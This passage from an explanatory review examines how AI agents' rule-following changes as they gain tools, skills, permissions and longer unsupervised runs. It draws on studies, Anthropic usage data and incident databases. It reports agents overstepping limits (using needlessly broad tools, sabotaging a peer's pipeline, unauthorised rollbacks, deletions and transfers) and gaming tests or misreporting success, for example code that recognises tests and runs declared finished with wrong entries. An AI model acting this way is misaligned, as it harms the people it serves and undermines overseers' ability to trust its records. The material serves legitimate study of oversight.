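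Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts with tools also mention those tools by name, so the wording changed along with the options. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the two. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test set, and kept each request's text the same while adding to the set-up in steps. The average refusal rate was 92% in plain chat and 94% with a system prompt written for an agent but no tools. It fell to 77% when the researchers listed the tools but told the model to answer in prose, or to 69% if the system prompt also encouraged tool calls. When they told the model to act, it fell to 53%.

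Listing the tools therefore lowered refusals in all eight models before anyone asked them to use the tools. The size of the full drop varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of requests to refusing 10%, while Gemma 4 12B started at almost the same level and still refused 78%. Their refusal rates in chat did not predict this difference. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because a language model judged the answers in the set-ups without tools and a program that looked for tool calls scored the rest. Rodríguez and colleagues note this limitation. They add that Yu and colleagues had no set-up in which the model could see the tools but had to answer in text, and so could not separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to use it.

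Rodríguez and colleagues then looked at the models' internal activity and could tell from it whether a request was harmful, nearly as well with tools as without. But with tools present, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused. The link from belief to action was therefore weaker with tools, whereas Smolin and Wilder's method assumes it is stable.

### A tool that only reads

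Adding a search tool can make an agent less safe, even though search seems less risky than a payment tool because it changes nothing outside the agent. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found lower safety scores with retrieval switched on for Gemma models of every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) investigated why in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They matched 1,405 real web pages to 320 harmful requests and saved the pages so that every run used identical text. They then scored the answers of eight models from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

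Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the scores, by 25% on average compared with no page. When a model fetched a page and answered in one step, the average score over all pages was 2.66. When the researchers pasted the same page into the prompt, so that the model used no tool, it was 2.47. Much of the effect therefore comes from having relevant text at hand. The tool call adds a smaller and less consistent amount, since the score with the tool was higher than with pasted text in only five of the eight models. When a model fetched the page in response to a harmless first message and got the harmful request afterwards, the average was 2.44, which suggests that part of the effect comes from handling the fetch and the request together.

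Giving the refund agent access to product pages or a help forum would be a grant of this type. The access itself moves no money, but it changes the text the agent reads before deciding on a payment it could already make.

### More authority than the task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents given powerful tools save them for cases that require them, as an owner might expect. They used 11 models and 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent five turns and six tools, three with narrow powers and three with broad ones. Any of the six could do the job alone. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent could choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

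The researchers counted the scenarios in which an agent used a broad tool while a narrow one remained untried. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10% of scenarios, but six of the 11 models exceeded 30%, and Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%. Errors had a strong effect. GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool straight away in only five scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

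The study has no comparison group without the broad tools, but the rate in such a group would be zero by definition. The results therefore give a rough estimate of q, the uncovered share, for an agent that has only ever had narrow tools. If the rate were 10%, the worst-case bound based on 598 clean cases would rise from 0.5% to about 10.5%. A system whose connections rarely fail should produce fewer such cases than this test did.

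Ordinary safety training didn't transfer well to the choice between narrow and broad tools. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Ministral 8B trained to refuse harmful agent tasks. The training had cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the same training lowered the harm score but made the choice of tools worse. Training models directly to prefer narrow tools worked much better, reducing Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of broad tools to 27%.

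Written limits may not be enough either. Many agents now load *skills*, documents that explain how to carry out a type of task. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the authority a task requires. Models received skill documents that described in plain language what the skill could and couldn't do, but they still failed at choosing tools on 45.2% to 66.6% of queries.

### Skills that improve the record

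A skill gives an agent no new tools or permissions, but it can make the agent better at using the ones it has. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without skills, keeping the model, tools, permissions and starting state the same. None of the skills had a harmful purpose. The researchers tested five fairly small models on 316 pairs of related benign and harmful requests, covering online services, general computer use and a simulated household.

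Skills raised accuracy on the benign requests by 10.3 percentage points on average, and raised the share of harmful-request runs with an unsafe action by the same amount. Unsafe actions increased for every model on every set of tasks. In a closer look at one model, Qwen3-30B, skills made 50 of 151 previously safe runs unsafe and 11 of 165 previously unsafe runs safe. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent didn't achieve the harmful goal, so those runs wouldn't appear in a log of completed harm.

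Because the two averages come from different requests, an owner whose customers are nearly all honest would see only the first. The researchers also revised the skills over 100 rounds, choosing revisions by their results on benign tasks. Accuracy rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions by another 4.9 points. An owner who followed the benign results would have had more and more reason to grant autonomy, even as the agent became more dangerous with dishonest users.

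The content of the skills explains much of this. Across all the tests, 53.4% of runs on harmful requests included an unsafe action when the skills suited the task, compared with 43.4% for randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length. For Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the unsafe rate on all three sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested a separate checker that reviews each tool call before it runs. With skills loaded, the checker cut Qwen3-30B's unsafe rate from 86.7% to 44.0% on the household tasks and from 30.7% to 6.9% on the online services, and the agent kept some of its gain in accuracy.

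### Options that reduce violations

More options don't always make behaviour worse. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the automated tests contradicted the written specification. The agents had instructions to follow the specification, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated. On one set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when it could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

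These results fit the pattern of more access leading to more violations. But the researchers also gave agents another option, telling them they could flag a faulty task for a human and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The refund agent's option of passing a case to the clerk may also reduce violations. If so, widening the agent's autonomy by removing both the clerk and this option would lose the clerk's corrections and could also make the agent's own choices worse.

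### An action that was available all along

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, kept tools and permissions fixed and varied how the instructions described the agent's situation. In the main experiment, two copies of the same model each prepare a software release on a shared system. Each has its own pipeline, a series of automated jobs that must finish before a deadline. An agent's written assignment covers only its own pipeline, but its account can also cancel the other agent's jobs. Kanchi calls a change that an agent makes to the other agent's pipeline a crossing, and a program detects crossings from the logs.

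The experiment varied three things independently. The reward depended either on the agent's own result or on its result relative to its peer's. The instructions varied in whether they listed the action on the peer's pipeline among the agent's options, and in whether they stated what that action would achieve. Under the relative reward, an agent that scores S against a peer's score of T receives 50 + (S − T)/2, so reducing a peer's score from 100 to 0 gains the agent 50 points. Each of three models ran 52 episodes in each of the eight combinations. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, with a crossing. The "not listed" rows each combine two sets of 52 episodes, all without a crossing.

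| Reward | Action on the peer's pipeline | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

This complicates the idea that granting permission changes behaviour. Every agent in the table had permission to interfere with its peer and had the tool to do so throughout, but none did when the instructions didn't list the action. Listing the action wasn't enough by itself, since no agent took it when the agent's reward depended only on its own result and the instructions didn't state the action's effect.

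Rodríguez and colleagues found that merely making tools visible lowered refusals, which seems to conflict with this. The results probably differ because their users asked for the harmful act, making the listed tools directly relevant, whereas nobody in Kanchi's experiment asked an agent to interfere with its peer. An unused permission may have little effect until a request or a menu draws attention to it.

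That is partly reassuring for an owner who wants to rely on an old record, because a permission that nothing in the agent's instructions mentions may leave its behaviour much as it was. But it also makes a clean record under the new permission less valuable. An owner who saw 52 clean episodes of Sonnet 4.5 with the action unlisted could calculate an upper bound of 5.6% on its rate of crossing. After a change to the listed options, the rate could be 52 out of 52 under the same permissions. The refund shop might give its agent write access to accounts in March, see no misuse for six months, and then add a line to the agent's menu saying that updating payment details closes a complaint faster. Misuse could then begin in September without any new permission appearing in the access log.

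Some of GLM-5's apparent restraint was a failure to respond, since it returned empty text in 28% to 35% of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions. In a smaller experiment with a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten episodes when the action wasn't listed, so listing the action isn't strictly necessary for crossing. In the main experiment, the agent that started behind never completed its own release, so the results can't show whether agents gave up a workable honest strategy to sabotage their peers.

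Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cross in any of 100 episodes. In the most tempting version of the incident queue, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine episodes out of ten. But the 100 episodes are spread over several conditions, including 20 episodes in which the instructions didn't list the action. Each newer model faced the most tempting version only ten times, and ten episodes without a crossing are compatible with a crossing rate of up to 26%. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested. When the newer models explained their refusals, they cited harm or fairness about 88% of the time and the limits of their assignment only about 28%, so they might be less careful about overstepping an assignment when they see no harm in it.

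Kanchi also tested a program that blocked any action an agent tried to take on its peer's incident. Over 40 episodes per model, it reduced the peer's needlessly missed deadlines from 15 to none for Sonnet 4.5 and from 14 to none for DeepSeek. It couldn't stop agents from exaggerating the severity of their own incidents to jump the queue, because reporting severity was part of their assignment. When a language model did the checking instead, one such exaggeration made a peer miss its deadline. Limiting what an agent may touch works well against the actions the limit covers, but an agent can also do harm through actions that are part of its job.

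### From test rates to deployment rates

These experiments are strong evidence that the same model can behave differently when its options change, even if the task and the rules don't. They are much weaker evidence about how often a deployed agent would misbehave. Yu and colleagues designed their requests as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) used realistic tasks with little pressure to break the rules and found that violations were rare overall. Making a forbidden shortcut more useful or indispensable raised the violation rate more than making the task sound important did, which is consistent with Kanchi's finding that a stated payoff has a large effect.

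An agent's violation rate in deployment depends on how often dangerous situations arise. Suppose an agent behaves like Mistral in the payment experiment, breaking the rules on 76% of transfers presented as internal adjustments and on no plain ones. If one request in a thousand is presented as an internal adjustment and the rest are plain, the overall violation rate is 0.076%. A log of 598 cases would then have about a 63% chance of containing no violations. The low rate and the clean log would both be accurate, but the agent would still break the rules on most requests presented as internal adjustments, and a dishonest customer could learn to send those on purpose.

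The rates also can't be carried over to newer models. Most of the models in these studies are small or have since been replaced, and the two newest Claude models Kanchi tested did far better than their predecessor. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, newer Claude models also cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but GPT-5, the most capable model they tried, cheated on 76% of tasks in one set. An owner would do better to repeat the comparison with the actual agent and tools than to borrow a rate from another model. Such a test can be cheap. Kanchi's evaluation of the two safeguards cost $242 in model fees. But a test that followed these studies' designs would cover only short runs. Gupta and colleagues scored proposed tool calls without carrying them out, and Yang and colleagues stopped after five turns, so neither study gave an agent time to build on its own mistakes.

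## Experiments on longer unsupervised runs

When the clerk reads the refund agent's log only on Fridays, the agent can start later cases from its own uncorrected mistakes, and its old record includes few cases like that. How much this matters depends largely on whether those mistakes make further ones more likely.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which surveys 1,547 papers, distinguishes between the amount of text a model can read at once, a system's ability to keep information between steps, and a task's horizon. Any of the three can cause an agent trouble on a long run, and the remedies differ.

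### Independent errors

The simplest model of a long run assumes that every step has the same chance p of being right, whatever happened before, and that one wrong step makes the run fail. A run of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of success is 95% for 50 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

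H = ln s / ln p.

Small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer runs. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can take 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and one that gets 99.9% right can take 693 steps with the same success rate.

In this model, the shop can measure p on short runs and calculate the success rate for longer ones, though the calculation magnifies any uncertainty in p. A run of 598 clean steps establishes only that the agent is right at least 99.5% of the time. At that minimum, it would complete 50 steps without error 78% of the time, and 1,000 steps less than 1% of the time. Still, a short record can in principle predict the errors in a longer run, unless p depends on what the agent has already done.

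### The square of the horizon

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions, studied this problem well before language-model agents existed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved the year before. Suppose the learner errs in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the learner would average εT mistakes over T steps. But a mistake can put it in a situation the expert never reached, where nothing limits its error rate, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t then leads to up to T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Adding these up over every possible step for the first mistake gives about εT²/2, and the published bound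 is εT².

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which errors grow like this. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, and errs 0.1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. At that rate, it would average 0.05 mistakes over 50 items. When it has to use its own previous predictions instead, it averages 1.2 mistakes over 50 items and 4.7 over 100.

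The clerk serves as the expert for the refund agent. The clerk corrects every draft, so the agent stays in situations that a competent person would have produced, and the record measures its error rate in those situations.

The 2011 paper's remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on those answers as well. The bound on extra loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the run length T. If the mistake is irreversible, such as deleting an order history that later cases depend on, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

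Later work narrowed the conditions under which error grows quadratically. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a learner can avoid quadratic growth without further help from the expert if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, uses the same parameters at every step, and can in principle represent the expert exactly. This result applies to experts who always act the same way in the same situation. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines learners that cannot represent the expert exactly, whose errors can amplify again. The training data contain enough information to prevent this, but efficient algorithms can use that information only up to a limit.

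Quadratic growth is therefore possible, depending on the training and the task. The shop can't work out from the theory which case it is in, so it needs measurements.

### Errors in the agent's own history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only in carrying it out. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

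The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't just one mistake carrying forward. They considered that the model might struggle as the text gets longer, or that its earlier mistakes might make further ones more likely, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

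To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which is self-conditioning. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the effect of length almost disappeared, but self-conditioning remained.

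The perfect history closely resembles the refund agent's record under review, where the clerk has corrected all the past work the agent sees. If a model self-conditions, its accuracy on such a record overstates its accuracy on a long unsupervised run, even if the cases get no harder.

Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. This protection may be weaker for an agent that has to build on its earlier work.

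Because the running total is an artificial task, the researchers also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistance, 33% on WebShop and 48% on the simulated household ALFWorld. These are rough judgements and cover only failed runs. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed, cites a further sign from software repair. In a model fitted to results on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, treating repeated attempts as independent overstated the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

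### How success declines with length

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured success directly at different horizons, using nine models, four kinds of task and 10,664 runs. In the task closest to real agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool to inspect each one, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

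| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Mittal reports that a geometric curve, the p^t of the simple model, described the decline better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success mostly held up to some length and then collapsed. The rates in the table also fall faster than they would if errors were independent. If Qwen2.5 72B succeeds on 87% of eight-step runs, it should succeed on about 75% of 16-step runs, since each is two eight-step runs in a row. The measured rate was 13%. Accuracy also fell within long runs, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last.

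All the rates in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. Fifteen four-step runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%, so some of the drops that look sudden may be more gradual. The models are also old, and newer ones should last much longer. In another of Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. But the decline will probably still be hard to predict in newer models. Someone who tested GPT-4o mini only on chains of two and four links would have seen no failures.

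Mittal also writes that agents rarely recover from errors, which seems too pessimistic as a general rule. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop programs, and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 46% to 66% for the three models that operated a desktop, and 33% for an agent using GPT-5 on web tasks. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent gave no visible sign of noticing the error.

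Agents that had recovered from an error also tended to do better with later errors of the same type. A history that includes a mistake and its correction may therefore help an agent, whereas the histories in the running-total experiment contained only the mistakes. But this evidence is observational, and some runs may have been easier than others.

These recoveries make the worst case of the imitation-learning bound less likely, since they keep u small for many errors. But 678 errors persisted to the end of the run. Most of the slips that an agent can fix by itself, such as typing in the wrong field, are also reversible, so a shop can't assume the same recovery rate for a refund that has already reached a customer's bank.

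### Rules that a summary leaves out

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run nearly fills the window, the software around the model usually replaces the full history with a summary of the work so far, a step called *compaction*, and the run continues from the summary. A short run may never need compaction, so a record of short runs may contain no example of the agent working from a summary.

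A summary of an agent's history can keep the goal but lose the limits on how to pursue it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case in a simulation. An operator told an agent to inspect a failed software release and plan a rollback, but not to carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to report this and wait for the person in charge of the release. The agent inspected the release and ran the check, which failed. The software then replaced the history with a summary that gave the objective, the failed check and the fact that a direct rollback was possible, but omitted the instruction not to carry one out. On its next turn the agent rolled back the live system. When the summary included that instruction, the same model asked the person in charge for permission.

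The researchers repeated this kind of experiment with five models in six settings, varying whether the agent still had its rules and whether a forbidden action was available. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. Each cell in the table gives the share of 300 runs in which the agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
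|---|---|---|
| Rules still in the context | 0% | 9% |
| Rules missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column follow almost by definition, since an agent can't complete an action it doesn't have. The second column is informative, and its average is 55%. Adding urgency to the task mattered much less, with an average of 49% without urgency and 61% with it.

In ten further settings, all with urgency and a forbidden action available, agents without their rules overstepped in 62% of 250 runs. In one setting, customer refunds, they transferred money without authority in 48% of runs. With the rules restored and everything else the same, there were no violations in 250 runs. Shortening the history did no harm by itself. Ying and colleagues also tested summaries that kept the rules in four of the settings, and agents overstepped in none of 100 runs, compared with 87% when the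 summary left the rules out.

An agent in this experiment no longer has the instruction, so breaking it isn't defiance. The researchers also wrote the defective summaries on purpose, so the results don't show how often real summaries lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured this in summaries that agents wrote themselves. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely came back. Even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

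Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone and 36% of those about how to work. Scores on the benchmark tasks barely changed with the frequency of compaction for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so an owner who judged long runs by whether the agent finished the job could miss the lost instructions.

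A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation, and violations have other causes. Some of Salle and colleagues' agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of losing a rule on behaviour. Prompted by a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's email, they asked an agent to suggest messages for deletion and told it to wait for approval before deleting any. The agent never deleted messages without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but it did in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction.

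The summarising methods in Wang and colleagues' main tests kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. Much of the difference is probably because the tests mostly used smaller open models and placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated material. Owners should measure the rate for their own system.

### Goals taken over from an earlier history

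An agent can also keep its instructions but gradually stop following them, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions to maximise profit, but received emails and news reports pressing it to favour environmentally friendly companies. The researchers measured drift as the share of the fund invested in stocks that served the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models they tested showed almost no drift.

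They then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and let them manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, adopted the drift and usually increased it. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the correct goal but did not fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently in this test, though only GPT-5.1 did so across all the fund experiments.

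In a further test, the fund's goal was low emissions for a set period and then profit. Inherited drift was worse after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one. Many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

A clean 30-step record would therefore have been accurate for these models but a poor guide to how they would act with a bad history. A shop could create that situation by giving a new agent the old agent's unfinished cases. It is less clear whether a model would drift far enough by itself to cause the same effect, since the newer models didn't do so in 30 steps. The effect also depends on the setting, as most models recovered well when the researchers repeated the test with agents that set the order of a hospital's emergency queue. Each experiment used only five or ten random variations, with a choice between two simple goals.

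### Repairing the context

Lost rules are the easiest of these failures to fix. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instructions into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions, and compliance in their tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports a similar benefit from pinning rules. It also distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that remain in a long context but lose influence as the text around them grows. A separate list may not fully fix the second problem. In the email experiment, restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

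Removing old mistakes from the history is less reliable. In the running-total task, showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Mittal shortened the history in three other tasks and found that success fell more steeply with length. Trimming removes information that later steps depend on along with the mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* points out that it also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results. It helped one family of models at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner.

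Cleaning an agent's history can even do harm if the mistake still exists outside it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents in a planning task just after they had stored a wrong entry, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured the share of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries that the new model got right. A truthful note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Both the note and the rewritten history contained the right answer, but the rewritten history gave the new model no reason to repair the stored entry.

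In a second experiment, a message reporting that a database change had succeeded improved task completion only when the change had taken effect. In that case, the message raised the share of completed tasks from 38% to 49%. When the change hadn't taken effect, the share was 28% with the success message and 45% with a message reporting failure.

In the planning task, some runs also looked successful when they weren't, without any editing by the researchers. The agents declared 1,074 of the 1,350 original runs finished, but 393 of those still contained a wrong entry that the tool had confirmed storing. A log built from tool confirmations and the agent's own reports would count these 393 runs as successes, and better summaries wouldn't correct the count. Before a shop uses such a log to justify checking only on Fridays, somebody has to compare it with the actual accounts.

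## Usage data and incidents: what happened when agents were given more latitude

In these experiments, researchers decided which tools an agent had and how long it ran, but in ordinary use the owner decides, often by changing a setting once the agent seems trustworthy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people do this. It covers sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

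By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

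Some users also let the agent work for much longer per turn. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. It grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

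### Trust and error rates

The figures on approvals, interruptions and turn length don't measure how often the agent makes mistakes. Users switch on automatic approval both when the agent makes few mistakes and when they haven't noticed its mistakes. If users interrupt 9 turns in every 100, they could be catching nine out of ten turns that go wrong, or nine out of thirty. They also interrupt for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% comes from the switch to automatic approval, because users who approve each command can reject a bad one before it runs instead of interrupting it later.

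The growth in automatic approval could also partly reflect which users stayed. The figures by experience cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who got poor results from the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many. Anthropic adds that some users may simply have been adjusting a cautious default to their preferences.

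The staff figures cover outcomes, but Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic also released new models during those months. If the newer models made fewer mistakes, success would rise and interventions would fall even if nobody's trust had changed. That improvement wouldn't show that an unchanged model can safely work with less supervision.

As evidence of the overhang, Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this figure directly with turn length, because METR measured how long the tasks take a human and tested the model without real consequences. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for unsupervised work. An owner might accept it for a program that automated tests will check, but would be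 unlikely to accept it for issuing refunds.

About half of the sampled tool calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the result before anyone relies on it. The same trust may not be reasonable in medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. Only 0.8% of all the sampled calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for complex ones, so agents had less supervision on work where errors are probably harder to foresee.

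Still, many daily users keep automatic approval on, and most would presumably turn it off if the agent kept ruining their work. This is some evidence that their trust is justified, at least for errors they notice.

### Counts of overstepping

Two studies from late 2026 classify reported failures, including cases where agents did more than people had authorised. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI for failures in how agents carried out delegated work. The search found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Of these failures, 498 (7.5%) were "unsanctioned scope expansion", where the agent acted outside the task, and 276 (4.2%) were "under-escalation", where it took a consequential step without asking.

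These percentages are shares of complaints. People post about unusual or infuriating events, and nobody knows how many tasks their agents completed without trouble. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues checked the Reddit counts against a survey of 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and said whether they had experienced each kind of failure. The Reddit and survey rankings of failures were essentially uncorrelated. The users also tended to rate the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, which weakens the argument that people would turn automatic approval off if it were harming them.

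Over the 18 months of posts, the share of complaints about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents wasting resources, continuing without progress or stopping too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions and people responded by giving them larger tasks. If so, users' success with small tasks led them to different problems. But these are shares of a total, so one can fall just because another grows.

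The November study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers 695 incidents from two public databases that rely mainly on press reports. It classes an incident as low-autonomy if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high-autonomy if the agent led the work. An incident could involve several kinds of failure. The table shows three of the twelve kinds, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

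| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond the current request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Authority granted for one purpose extends to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

Systems went beyond the request equally often in the low-autonomy and high-autonomy groups. However, the low-autonomy cases include an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph, while the high-autonomy cases include an agent that bought eggs when asked to find cheap ones.

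These counts don't show how often autonomous agents fail, because neither database records how many tasks agents performed at each level of autonomy. The 91 cases of high-autonomy agents going beyond the request would imply a rate about five times that of low-autonomy agents if they performed a tenth as many tasks, but about a nineteenth if they performed ten times as many. Most of the high-autonomy reports also come from the later years of the decade covered, so the groups differ in technology as well as supervision. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed more than 200 incidents.

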